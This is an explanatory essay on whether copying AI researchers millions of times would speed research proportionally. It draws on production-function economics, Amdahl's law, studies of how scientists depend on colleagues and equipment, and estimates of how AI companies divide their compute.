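# Whether mass-produced AI researchers would be limited by compute, colleagues and markets

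## Why talent alone does not determine output

An automated researcher is an AI system that reads papers, writes code, runs experiments and interprets the results. AI companies already use such systems for part of their research and want to automate much more of it. OpenAI has announced the goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (Toner, Beers and colleagues, *When AI Builds AI*, 2026). A human scientist takes decades to grow up and train, whereas the owner of a trained AI system can run as many copies as the available chips allow. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected that the chips used to train a very capable model could later run millions of copies of it, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

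Suppose, then, that a company could copy one of the best living researchers a million times. Would research go a million times faster?

*Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, reports how five current or former researchers at leading AI companies answered a smaller version of this question in March 2024. They were asked to imagine that each employee of their company had 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, and that the company had the chips to run them. This would give the company 900 times as much cognitive labour (thinking work, whether people or machines do it). The interviewees guessed that AI progress would go between 2 and 20 times faster, far short of 900, and most said the main limit was the time that experiments take to run. The sample was small and came from the interviewers' own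 professional networks, and the interviewees stressed how unsure they were.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting such a gap runs as follows.

1. Research needs several inputs: thinking, but also equipment, experiments, data and people to work with.
2. Copying a researcher multiplies only the thinking.
3. The other inputs grow slowly by comparison.
4. Extra thinking cannot take their place.

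If all four are true, a million copies of an AI researcher would yield much less than a million times the research. Few people dispute that research needs more than thought, so most of the disagreement is about how slowly the other inputs grow and how far thought can replace them.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. This is extraordinarily fast for an industry that builds factories, but slow compared with copying software, which takes almost no time. At that rate, the stock of chips would need more than eleven years to grow a million-fold.

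The proposed limits rest on different premises. Machine-learning researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or compute. A shortage of compute for experiments holds research back only if the supply of chips lags and researchers cannot learn the same thing from a smaller experiment by thinking carefully. Data and laboratory work raise the same two issues in a harder form. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, and Amodei points out that particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence might help them mainly by getting the next accelerator finished sooner.

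A perfect copy of a top researcher would also have that researcher's judgement, the skill of choosing which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Judgement could therefore limit output only if automated researchers turned out to be worse at choosing research than at carrying it out, so that people still had to make the choices. Human judgement would then be another scarce input that copying AI researchers does not increase.

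A million copies of an AI researcher amount to a million times the thinking only if somebody can divide the research into that many different useful tasks and combine the results, which is called parallelisation. The research group Epoch AI has argued, in *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, that methods for dividing up research have usually improved fast enough that a lack of inputs has been the greater limit. It adds that this could change if automation makes the inputs grow very quickly. Markets matter after the discovery. Customers, factories and regulators do not help anyone find a new drug, but the good the drug does depends on them, and copying researchers does not multiply them.

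### Production functions and substitution

Economists make this argument with a production function, which gives the output for each combination of inputs. An input's marginal product is the extra output from adding one more unit of it while the others stay fixed. Amodei gives the example of an air force that has run out of planes and so gains little from hiring more pilots. A pilot's marginal product is close to zero when every plane has a crew, but high when planes stand idle.

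Planes and pilots are complements, while gas and electric heating are substitutes. Most pairs of inputs fall somewhere between, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 0, the inputs combine only in fixed proportions. If σ is below 1, they count as complements, and a fixed quantity of one caps output however much the other increases. There is no cap when σ is above 1, where the inputs count as substitutes. There is also no cap at exactly 1, though each addition raises output by less than the last.

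The standard formula with a constant σ is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this formula to AI research. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI improves its own software, while the stock of chips stays fixed. Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute and L is cognitive labour. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of compute relative to labour. The number ρ (rho) is another way of expressing σ. It is negative when σ is below 1, zero when σ is 1 and positive when σ is above 1. At ρ = 0 the formula would divide by zero, but as ρ approaches zero the formula approaches K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb–Douglas function.

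With equal weights on the two inputs (α = 0.5) and both labour (L) and compute at 1, output is 1, which represents today's pace. If labour grows while compute stays at 1 and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks. With ρ = −0.4, it falls to about 0.40 for tenfold labour and 0.06 for a thousandfold. As L^ρ approaches zero, output approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/ρ), which is about 5.7 times today's pace when ρ = −0.4.

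| Cognitive labour, compared with today | Pace if ρ = −0.4 (σ ≈ 0.71) | Pace if ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83) | Pace if ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 | 24 | 1,000 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

So a million copies don't produce a million times as much research in any of these cases. Even with no ceiling, they produce only a thousand times as much. With ρ = −0.4, nearly all of the gain comes early. At the start, 1% more labour increases the pace of research by 0.5%, but after a thousandfold increase in labour, another 1% increases it by only about 0.06%.

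According to Forethought, the figure of −0.4 for ρ corresponds roughly to an estimate of 0.7 for σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which was used for want of a better number. Estimates for AI research itself are few and inconclusive. The interviewees' guesses still leave a wide range. If 900 times the labour produced a twofold speed-up, ρ would be about −1, and if it produced a twentyfold speed-up, ρ would be about −0.07. Even these values are rough, because the interviewees were imagining a world in which compute kept growing.

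It is also hard to estimate ρ from past experience. Doubling the labour multiplies the pace by 1.38 if ρ is −0.4 and by 1.41 if it is zero, a difference that would be hard to detect in practice. With a million times the labour, however, the pace in the two cases differs by a factor of almost 180. Toner and colleagues ran into the same problem at a workshop of AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts in July 2025. When no major bottleneck (an input or step whose scarcity holds back the whole) has appeared yet, it is hard to know whether none exists or whether one exists but has not yet started to limit progress.

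The formula's ceiling rises in proportion to compute, so twice the chips means twice the maximum pace. As a multiple of the present pace, the ceiling also depends on the starting point. With ρ still at −0.4, a laboratory with the same chips and a hundredth of the cognitive labour would have a ceiling about 144 times its present pace, because so much of its equipment is idle. A ceiling of 5.7 assumes that AI companies today would gain equally from 1% more thinking and 1% more compute. If they are short of good researchers, the ceiling is higher.

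### The same limit counted in time

A simpler version needs only a calendar. Say a project takes ten months, and one of those months is waiting for cells to grow. However fast the other nine go, the project still takes a month, so it can go at most ten times faster. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for programs running on many processors. If N workers can share a fraction p of the work and the rest has to happen in sequence, the speed-up, in the notation of *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), is

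S(N) = 1/((1−p) + p/N).

With p = 0.9, ten workers make the project 5.3 times faster, a hundred make it 9.2 times faster, and a million make it just under 10 times faster. This speedup formula is the constant-elasticity formula with ρ = −1 and weights of 1−p and p. Assuming that every step must happen in sequence and that none can substitute for another therefore means assuming σ = 0.5, which is more limiting than any value in the table.

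*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, an essay in The Gradient, gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids. If AI takes over the summaries, people still have to pipette before anyone can write the next paper. In practice, AI may speed up every step, but unequally. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) asked respondents to judge maximum speed-ups, drawn from optimistic scenarios, of about 100 times for thinking tasks and 25 times for physical ones. At those rates, a project that now spends half its time on each would go 40 times faster, much closer to the figure for physical tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that once its AI model was writing most of the company's code, human review became the new bottleneck.

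In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) treats research as a long list of complementary tasks, some done by machines and some by people. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. In his model, if machines became infinitely good at everything they now do and the bottleneck parameter were −1, progress would be only 2.25 times faster. Making a third of the work instantaneous multiplies the pace by 1.5, and hiring 50% more people with the money no longer spent on machines multiplies it by 1.5 again.

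Much more depends on how many tasks the machines take over. If infinitely capable machines did a quarter of what human researchers now do, the limit in Jones's example would be 4 times today's pace, and if they did nine tenths it would be 225 times. The possible gain therefore varies greatly by field. It is enormous in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task is thinking, and smaller in drug development or particle physics, where a large share is experiment. Another economist, Charles Jones (2026), describes the whole economy similarly in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, as a chain with weak links.

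### Four meanings of "limited"

People who say research would hit a limit may mean any of four things, and they often cite evidence for one as if it proved another.

Amdahl's law is about how long a given project takes from start to finish. Many projects consist of experiments in sequence, where nobody can design the next one until the results of the last one are in, and adding colleagues doesn't change that.

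Researchers can make more discoveries by running more projects at once, even when the speed of each project is capped. In 1988 the computer scientist John Gustafson replied to Amdahl that people with more processors tend to take on bigger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. Similarly, a million researchers who cannot speed up one experiment could start thousands of others alongside it, if they have the laboratories. Amodei thinks that many, perhaps most, of the great discoveries in biology are independent enough to pursue in parallel. The total pace of discovery becomes limited when projects compete for the same scarce input, such as chips, or when the remaining ideas get harder to find. Discoveries would still accumulate under such a limit. At 5.7 times today's pace, for example, five years of progress would take less than eleven months.

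More research does not necessarily create more economic value. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case where AI systems keep getting better at improving algorithms but not much better at the broader work that the economy pays for. AI research would then accelerate, but economic output would not. Good ideas can also go unused because of barriers to implementation, which the Economic Innovation Group's essay *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* warns will persist. Conversely, a handful of discoveries can be worth more than thousands of others.

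The owner of the automated researchers may earn little from a useful discovery, because competitors could copy it or customers could pay much less than it is worth to them. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI companies' revenue is probably a small share of the value they create. A company with fewer useful results could therefore earn far more than one with many, if it had better market access (the ability to get a discovery to people who will use it or pay for it).

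### Temporary and permanent caps

Any of these caps may be temporary, most obviously because the scarce input can grow. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and so raise the cap.

Substitution may also get easier with time. Labour and capital look like strong complements from one year to the next but much weaker ones over decades, and Forethought borrows an explanation for this from Charles Jones. A firm that suddenly has twice the workers cannot do much with them on its existing machines, but eventually it invents methods that suit the new mix. Forethought conjectures that fast-thinking automated researchers might make this change in days or weeks. That could happen only if finding the new methods does not itself take many slow experiments.

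The acceleration can instead be temporary, which Cunningham and colleagues call a "growth spurt". Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes that each use half of the compute, and AI is good at improving just one of them. Progress is quick at first. But even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, the total would only fall by half, and any further reduction would have to come from the other process.

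Few limits on what intelligence can achieve look permanent. Amodei counts physical laws as permanent limits, along with chaotic systems that no amount of intelligence can predict far ahead. Anthropic's examples of what intelligence cannot speed up include learning what a drug does over decades of use and reaching an election date set by the constitution. But a country can amend its constitution, and biologists may find an early sign in the blood that predicts a drug's effect many years later. Checking that prediction would still take those years the first time.

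## What place, colleagues and equipment do for talented scientists

Professors at famous universities publish more than professors at obscure ones, but this alone is poor evidence that famous universities make their staff more productive, because they may have hired better people. Nearly every comparison between scientists with good equipment, colleagues and funding and those without has this problem, since talented people tend to end up where the resources are.

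Social scientists have two main ways to study how much a scientist's output depends on things other than talent. Some compare people who looked equally able before their circumstances diverged. Others study events, such as a sudden death or a war, that changed scientists' circumstances for reasons unconnected with ability. None of these studies involves AI, but they measure what happens to research when some of its inputs are missing, which the models in the previous section had to assume.

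### The country a mathematician comes from

Mathematics needs hardly any equipment, so one might expect talent to count for nearly everything. Every year the International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems to teams of high-school students from around the world and scores each student out of 42. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, and compared those who had the same score in the same year but came from richer or poorer countries.

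About 26% of the participants from high-income countries went on to a doctorate in mathematics. Participants from low-income countries with equal scores were about 15 percentage points less likely to get one. They also produced about 29% fewer mathematics papers and received about 43% fewer citations, based on Agarwal and Gaule's estimates. The published figures are 34% and 56%, which somewhat overstate the gap because they are differences in the logarithm of one plus the number of papers or citations.

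The same estimates allow a rough comparison of place and talent. Each additional olympiad point was associated with about 2.7% more papers. Coming from a low-income country was therefore associated with about the same drop in papers as scoring 12 points lower, a large difference on a test where the average score was 16. Talent matters too. Among people with mathematics doctorates, olympiad gold medallists were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, as graduates of the ten leading departments.

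Agarwal and Gaule could not establish why the gap exists. Possible reasons are that poorer countries tend to have worse universities and that gifted students there may need a job that pays well soon. But if students in poorer countries train harder for the olympiad, or enter mainly to win a university place, a score of 30 could indicate less mathematical ability or interest than it would elsewhere. Much of the gap comes from people who never became mathematicians. Among the medallists, whose careers Agarwal and Gaule looked up by hand, those from poorer countries were no more likely to be found in other academic fields or in visible industry jobs.

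Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2021), in *Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science*, compared about 2,200 olympiad medallists from the same two decades by where they were working in 2016, allowing for olympiad score, year and country of origin. Measured by citation-weighted papers, those who had moved to the United States produced about five times as much mathematics as those who had stayed at home, and those who had moved to Britain or elsewhere produced about three times as much. Migrants to the United States were also far more likely to speak at the International Congress of Mathematicians, an honour that fewer than 1% of the stayers received. Migrants to other countries had no clear advantage over stayers in being chosen to speak.

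Moving cannot have caused all of this. American universities recruit people who already look promising, and by 2016 a successful mathematician would have had many more offers from abroad than an unsuccessful one. The data are also incomplete, because Agarwal and colleagues could trace only 55% of the medallists and counted the rest as stayers. People who publish mathematics are easier to find online than people who gave it up at 22, so the untraced medallists probably include many who published nothing. Counting them as stayers makes staying look worse than it was.

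The version published in *Research Policy*, *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023), partly answers this objection. It attributes most of the difference to academics who moved to the United States being more productive than those who stayed home, and less of it to differences in who entered academia. Selection among academics remains a problem, though, because the best of them are the most likely to get American jobs.

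The obstacle to moving is often money. In a survey of 610 recent olympiad participants, 66% of those from developing countries wanted to study in the United States and 25% did. Among the developing-country respondents asked why they had not applied to American universities, 57% said tuition or living costs were a very important reason, while only a small minority said the same of the immigration climate. Agarwal and colleagues calculated in 2021 that the scientific output of each future cohort would increase by 42% if everyone who wanted to study in the United States could do so. The 2023 version raises this to as much as 50%. In the 2021 calculation, they attributed the whole productivity gap to moving and assumed that the gap would stay the same however many people moved.

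### The department that hires them

*Productivity, prominence, and the effects of academic environment* (Way, Morgan and colleagues, 2019) covers 2,453 computer scientists in their first faculty jobs, at all 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates in the subject. To isolate the effect of the employer, the researchers formed 194 pairs of people who had trained at similarly prestigious universities and published about as much before their first faculty job, but whose jobs differed in prestige. Over the next five years, the person in the more prestigious department published 5.1 more papers on average.

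Way and colleagues also compared 359 pairs of researchers who had equally prestigious jobs but had trained at universities of differing prestige. They found no difference in the number of papers, although the person with the more prestigious doctorate still received about 300 more citations. Measured by papers, a computer scientist's productivity depended on their current employer and hardly at all on where they had trained.

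Pairs varied widely around the average of 5.1 papers. The person in the better department published more in only 57% of pairs, so most of the difference between any two people had other causes. Hiring committees also read letters of recommendation and meet the candidates, so they may spot potential that isn't visible in a publication record. Way and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain much, because the same potential should have led to more papers earlier. People with better jobs had published only slightly more beforehand, by 0.28 papers over five years for every ten places in the ranking. Prestigious departments also did not lose more of their junior faculty, which they would have done if they were weeding out the unproductive ones.

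If the department itself makes scientists more productive, it does so mostly by providing more people, according to Zhang, Wapman and colleagues (2022) in *Labor advantages drive the greater productivity of faculty at elite universities*. They combined the records of 78,802 faculty in 25 disciplines at 262 American universities with counts of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in funded positions. In disciplines where professors run research groups, the most prestigious tenth of institutions had 4.2 times as many of these junior researchers per professor as the least prestigious tenth, and in biology they had 8.2 times as many.

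Zhang and colleagues found that professors in disciplines with research groups published 1.92 papers a year, compared with 1.05 in disciplines without them. When they left out papers written with group members, the figures were almost the same, at 0.74 and 0.78. Junior researchers at elite universities were hardly more productive than those elsewhere, but elite universities had more of them per professor. Zhang and colleagues also followed 778 professors who changed universities mid-career. Three to four years after the move, those who had moved to universities with more funded researchers had 0.9 more group members than similar professors who had moved to universities with fewer.

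This last comparison shows that professors build bigger groups when more people are available. It does not directly test whether the bigger groups then published more, which Zhang and colleagues infer from other parts of the data. Each step up a ten-step prestige scale was associated with 0.06 more papers a year written with the group and 0.04 more written without it. A larger group does not obviously account for the second increase, which is about two fifths of the total gain, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it is unexplained.

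Paper counts don't measure quality. Way and colleagues found that computer scientists published more in departments with more doctoral students per professor, but the additional papers were not necessarily more highly cited. Size also seems to matter for outstanding work. *Global training and the collaborative structure of elite U.S. science* (2026) reports that teams that mixed foreign-trained and American-trained faculty produced elite work unusually often, but this advantage shrank sharply after adjustment for team size.

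*The European research elite* (2025), by contrast, found that the features of a person's institution did little to predict who would be among the highly productive academics in 11 countries. It suggests an old explanation from the sociology of science, that some researchers have a "sacred spark" and will work hard at research wherever they are. The evidence is largely academics' own attitudes and behaviour, and success may well produce enthusiasm as much as enthusiasm produces success. The study also addresses a slightly different question, since an institution could increase the output of everyone who works there and still be a poor predictor of who becomes exceptional.

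### Colleagues who die, leave or become unreachable

An automated researcher might do much of a doctoral student's work, but an eminent colleague's contribution is harder to measure. One way to estimate it is to see how other people's work changes when that colleague suddenly dies. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) identified 112 leading American life scientists who died unexpectedly while still active in research, at an average age of 57. They tracked 5,267 coauthors who worked at medical schools and compared them with similar coauthors of leading scientists who had not died.

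After a star scientist died, their coauthors' publications, weighted by how often articles in the same journals are cited, fell by 5 to 8% and had still not recovered many years later. The lower figure excludes papers written with the star, so lost joint projects don't explain the whole decline. Each star had an average of 47 coauthors in the sample, so the combined loss from each death equals the output of two to four average coauthors.

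The decline became statistically clear only after three or four years. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that many would not have felt the loss until they next applied for a grant. The researchers then looked at which groups of coauthors suffered most.

* Working at the same institution as the star made no detectable difference. Neither did the star's connections to the panels that award government grants.
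* Coauthors whose research topics overlapped most with the star's lost over a tenth more than the others.
* Losses also seemed larger when the star's work was heavily cited, though the evidence for this is weaker. Coauthors of especially well-funded stars did not lose noticeably more.
* The effect shrank with the coauthor's age and was indistinguishable from zero for people more than 25 years into their careers.

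This pattern suggests that losing the star's ideas hurt coauthors more than losing the star's influence. Azoulay and colleagues could not rule out every kind of influence, such as the star speaking privately to a journal editor. They also could not measure what the star had done for people who were not coauthors.

Two of the three economists later took part in a study of 452 eminent biomedical scientists who died early, this time following the scientists' fields. As before, collaborators published less in those fields after the death. But newcomers from outside began to publish more, and an unusually large share of their papers became highly cited. Outsiders had apparently been reluctant to challenge the leader of a field while that person was alive. A star can thus make collaborators more productive but discourage others from entering the field, so the loss to coauthors overstates the loss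 to science, and science may even gain overall.

In 1933 Germany's Nazi government passed a law that removed political opponents and Jewish scholars, including anyone with a single Jewish grandparent, from public posts. Within about two years, 13 to 18% of university researchers had lost their jobs, according to Onozuka (2012), in *大学学部内での研究者間ピア効果*, a Japanese review of the economist Fabian Waldinger's work on the episode. Several of those dismissed were Nobel laureates, and most of the group soon emigrated. Some departments lost more than half their members while others in the same university lost nobody, so researchers can compare the scientists who stayed in each.

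In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities between 1925 and 1938. He found no sign that those who stayed became less productive when their department lost colleagues. Even very eminent scientists had no measurable effect on others in the same department. An earlier version of the paper reported the same result for people in the same speciality, such as the theoretical physicists in a physics department. However, Waldinger (2009) found strong effects among coauthors, in agreement with the American evidence.

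The finding about departments is surprising and could be misleading. Scientists who stayed may have taken over the laboratories, assistants and budgets of those who had gone, and these extra resources could have hidden the harm of losing good colleagues. The data also stop five years after the dismissals began, which is a short time for the loss of conversations with colleagues to affect what scientists publish. Still, Azoulay and colleagues found the same thing half a century later in another country. Established scientists gained little from being in the same building as a great researcher, and much more from working with one on the same problems.

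Beginners depended much more on their surroundings. Waldinger also used the dismissals to show that doctoral students did considerably better when the local professors were good. He attributes the difference to students not yet having a professional network outside their university.

Scientists can also lose access to other people's research without losing any colleagues. The First World War cut scientists in Britain, France and their allies off from scientists in Germany and the other Central Powers, and a boycott kept the two sides apart for years after the fighting ended. In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) compared scientists whose fields had relied on leading research from abroad with scientists who could get most of theirs at home. They explain in a VoxEU article that they needed the war because a correlation between reading the best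 research and producing it proves very little. Highly productive scientists tend to cite each other, as the founders of quantum physics did in the 1920s.

After war broke out in 1914, scientists who had relied on foreign work published fewer papers in leading journals and produced less Nobel-nominated research. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents. Iaria and colleagues report that productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%, and that the most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines. Fields that depended on foreign journals may also have depended on foreign instruments and students, which the war disrupted too. If so, missing knowledge accounts for only part of the decline.

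### Losing scientists and losing buildings

Of these studies, only *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) directly compares people with equipment, using the dismissals of 1933 and the Allied bombing of German and Austrian universities during the Second World War. Bombers could seldom aim at a particular university building, so the damage had little to do with the quality of the science inside.

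| Loss to a department | Effect on output at first | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | Down 0.2 standard deviations | Loss persisted |
| 10% of its physical capital | Down 0.05 standard deviations | Department recovered |

A standard deviation here measures how much output normally varied. Losing a tenth of the scientists was about four times as damaging as losing a tenth of the facilities, even before counting the difference in recovery. Dismissing star scientists did much more harm than the average dismissal, which Waldinger attributes to their importance in attracting other good scientists.

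This is compatible with his finding that scientists who stayed were just as productive without their dismissed colleagues, because a department's output is the sum of what its members produce. The department lost the work the dismissed scientists would have done, and it could not recruit others of the same quality.

The recoveries differed because a government with enough money can rebuild a laboratory in a few years, while a leading physicist takes decades to train. Those who had fled Germany also had strong reasons not to return.

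Evidence from the 1930s and 1940s doesn't establish that science needs people more than it needs equipment. A department that loses one room in ten can squeeze into the other nine and share the instruments. It could hardly do that if it lost nine rooms in ten, or if it hired ten times as many scientists and kept the same building. Equipment also made up a smaller part of science in those decades than it does today in fields that depend on particle accelerators or large computers. Comparing equal percentage losses also leaves out cost. In some fields today, replacing a tenth of the equipment costs far more than employing a tenth of the staff for a year.

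### If copying replaces hiring

The biggest effects in this research come from its least reliable comparisons. Medallists who moved to the United States produced five times as much as those who stayed, but they had chosen to go and had been selected by American employers. Studies of sudden deaths are much closer to an experiment, and they found that a star scientist's death lowered coauthors' output by 5 to 8%. The dismissal of scientists in Germany, also close to an experiment, strongly affected their coauthors but had no effect that Waldinger could detect on colleagues in the same department. For established scientists, access to new ideas seems to have mattered more than having prestigious colleagues nearby. In Germany, losing scientists harmed research more than losing buildings did, and for longer.

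How much of this carries over to AI depends partly on the weight of equipment in a field. If Waldinger's ratio of four to one described research today, cognitive labour would have a weight of 0.8 and equipment a weight of 0.2 in the constant-elasticity formula from the previous section. With ρ at −0.4 and the equipment fixed, an unlimited number of automated researchers could then raise output to about 56 times its present level, compared with 5.7 times under equal weights. If the weights were reversed, which might be closer to the truth in a field that spends most of its money on machines, the ceiling would be only about 1.7 times. The German figures don't show which weights suit a field today, and none of these studies estimates ρ.

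The studies also describe much smaller changes than the arrival of a million automated researchers. In them, a department loses ten per cent of its members, or one university has four times as many junior researchers per professor as another. Zhang and colleagues argue that sustained increases in scientific labour should increase output in proportion. That may be a fair reading of their data, but additional people at American universities usually come with other resources, which copies of an automated researcher would not. The grants that pay for a postdoctoral researcher often pay for materials and equipment too, and a department that expands usually finds more space.

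Most of these studies also measure only what one scientist gains by moving while everyone else stays put. A young computer scientist benefits from a job in a better department because that department has more students, money and space per professor than others. If every computer scientist moved there, most of the advantage would disappear. Similarly, the first automated researcher to use a well-equipped laboratory might be extremely productive, but the ten-thousandth might spend its time waiting to use the equipment.

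However, copying would remove several obstacles that have kept talented people from producing much. An automated researcher needs no visa, scholarship or years of training, so it would not be held back like an olympiad medallist who cannot afford a good university. If Zhang and colleagues are right about why elite departments publish more, automated researchers could also be most useful to scientists who have laboratories and ideas but few students.

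It is less clear that copies could replace a lost coauthor. The dead scientists' coauthors seem to have lost access to ideas they could not easily get from anyone else, whereas copies of one system all start with the same knowledge. Access to outside research might not improve either. A company can give its copies everything its own staff know, but if rival companies keep their results secret, the copies will be cut off from that work, somewhat as German and French scientists were after 1914.

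The German lesson about recovery changes most when applied to AI. Germany could rebuild its laboratories within years but could not replace its scientists for decades. The owner of a trained AI system can restore a lost copy in minutes but needs years to build a chip factory or a particle accelerator.

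## What machine-learning research uses compute for

A machine-learning researcher's main equipment is computer chips. Few fields have equipment that is so easy to count in dollars or in operations.

### From a small test to the final training run

Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked eight machine-learning researchers and engineers how they spent their working days. They described thinking up hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing the results, reading other people's work and communicating their own. Running the experiments is the part of this work that uses chips.

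Suppose an AI researcher thinks of a change to a language model's design that should help the model learn more from the same text. The researcher writes the code and trains two small models, one with the change and one without. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token of text (a word or part of a word). Training a test model with a hundredth of the parameters on a hundredth of the text therefore takes about a ten-thousandth of the compute needed for the full-size model.

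If the change helps, the researcher repeats the comparison at several larger sizes to see whether the advantage grows or shrinks. Compute use rises at this stage, since one test at a tenth of full scale uses as much compute as a thousand of the original tests.

Next the laboratory has to combine the change with other people's improvements. Two changes that each save 20% of training compute save 36% together if they work independently, but much less if both fix the same weakness. Twenty promising changes make 190 pairs, so nobody tests every pair at large scale. The changes that survive go into the final training run, which produces the model the laboratory releases.

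Tests on small models can make a method look better or worse than it would be on large ones. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The method works on OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, but it might not have improved the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A laboratory that tried it only on small models could have abandoned one of the most useful techniques in the field.

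Other ideas help at every size but help large models more. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for pretraining, the main stage of training, by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the largest scale. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 8-fold for small models and 98-fold for large ones. Researchers can make up for some of this difference by reasoning carefully about small results, for instance by choosing the smallest size at which an effect should appear, but they have to run some large experiments to learn what that size is.

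### How AI companies divide their chips

Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference compute, mostly to serve customers. In that estimate, only about a tenth of the $5 billion paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. People often call the rest experiment compute, though it also paid for generating artificial training data and training models that OpenAI never released.

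The estimate is rough. It relies on documents investors saw in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" for accounting purposes. Epoch AI assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would account for about 12% of the total.

The cost of the final runs is even less certain. GPT-4.5's final run may have used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. Multiplying the lowest figures gives $130 million, and the highest gives almost $1.2 billion. Even the highest estimate is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so final runs probably took less than half of the money.

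MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies with much smaller budgets, show the same pattern. Both had to disclose their research spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these figures with the estimated cost of the models the companies had released. Final runs made up 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. MiniMax's share fits the idea that companies that are behind need fewer experiments because they can copy what has worked for the leaders, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on a single video model whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million.

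Denain and Wu also point out that shares of spending and shares of operations can differ. Chips sit idle more often during research, while somebody fixes a bug or a failed job waits to restart. If experiments got half as many operations out of each dollar as final runs did, a 90% share of the spending would give them about 82% of the operations. Better organisation could reduce this idle time and get more research out of the same chips.

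OpenAI used about three quarters of its compute for research in 2024, but divided it about evenly between research and serving customers (inference) in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Research spending still rose from about $5 billion to about $8 billion, because total compute spending grew to $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI took from press reports. The same chips can often do either job. Anthropic schedules training around the hours when customers are busiest, according to an unnamed source quoted in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026).

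Automated researchers would also use these chips. Every copy needs inference compute to think, so thinking and experimenting, two of the most important inputs to AI research, would draw on the same fixed supply. By contrast, a university that hires a postdoctoral researcher does not lose time on its particle accelerator. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much inference compute AI companies devote to research. That amount is growing fast at OpenAI, where researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026.

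Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that because automated researchers compete with experiments for compute, a company short of experiment compute should run none unless their ideas are better than those of the best people. That would be right if researchers contributed only ideas. But even a copy with no original ideas may save far more compute than it uses, by spotting a bug before a large run or stopping a failing run early.

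### How fast the supply grows

A company could avoid this choice if the supply of chips grew fast enough. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled.

More recent growth figures are lower. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023. These figures cover sales, not the total stock, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because older chips will become a small part of it. At 2.5-fold a year, a million-fold increase would take about 15 years, compared with about 11.5 years at the older estimate of 3.3-fold.

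For a while, leading companies can increase their compute faster than the world's total grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, their growth would depend almost entirely on how fast the industry could make chips.

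### What the researchers themselves expect

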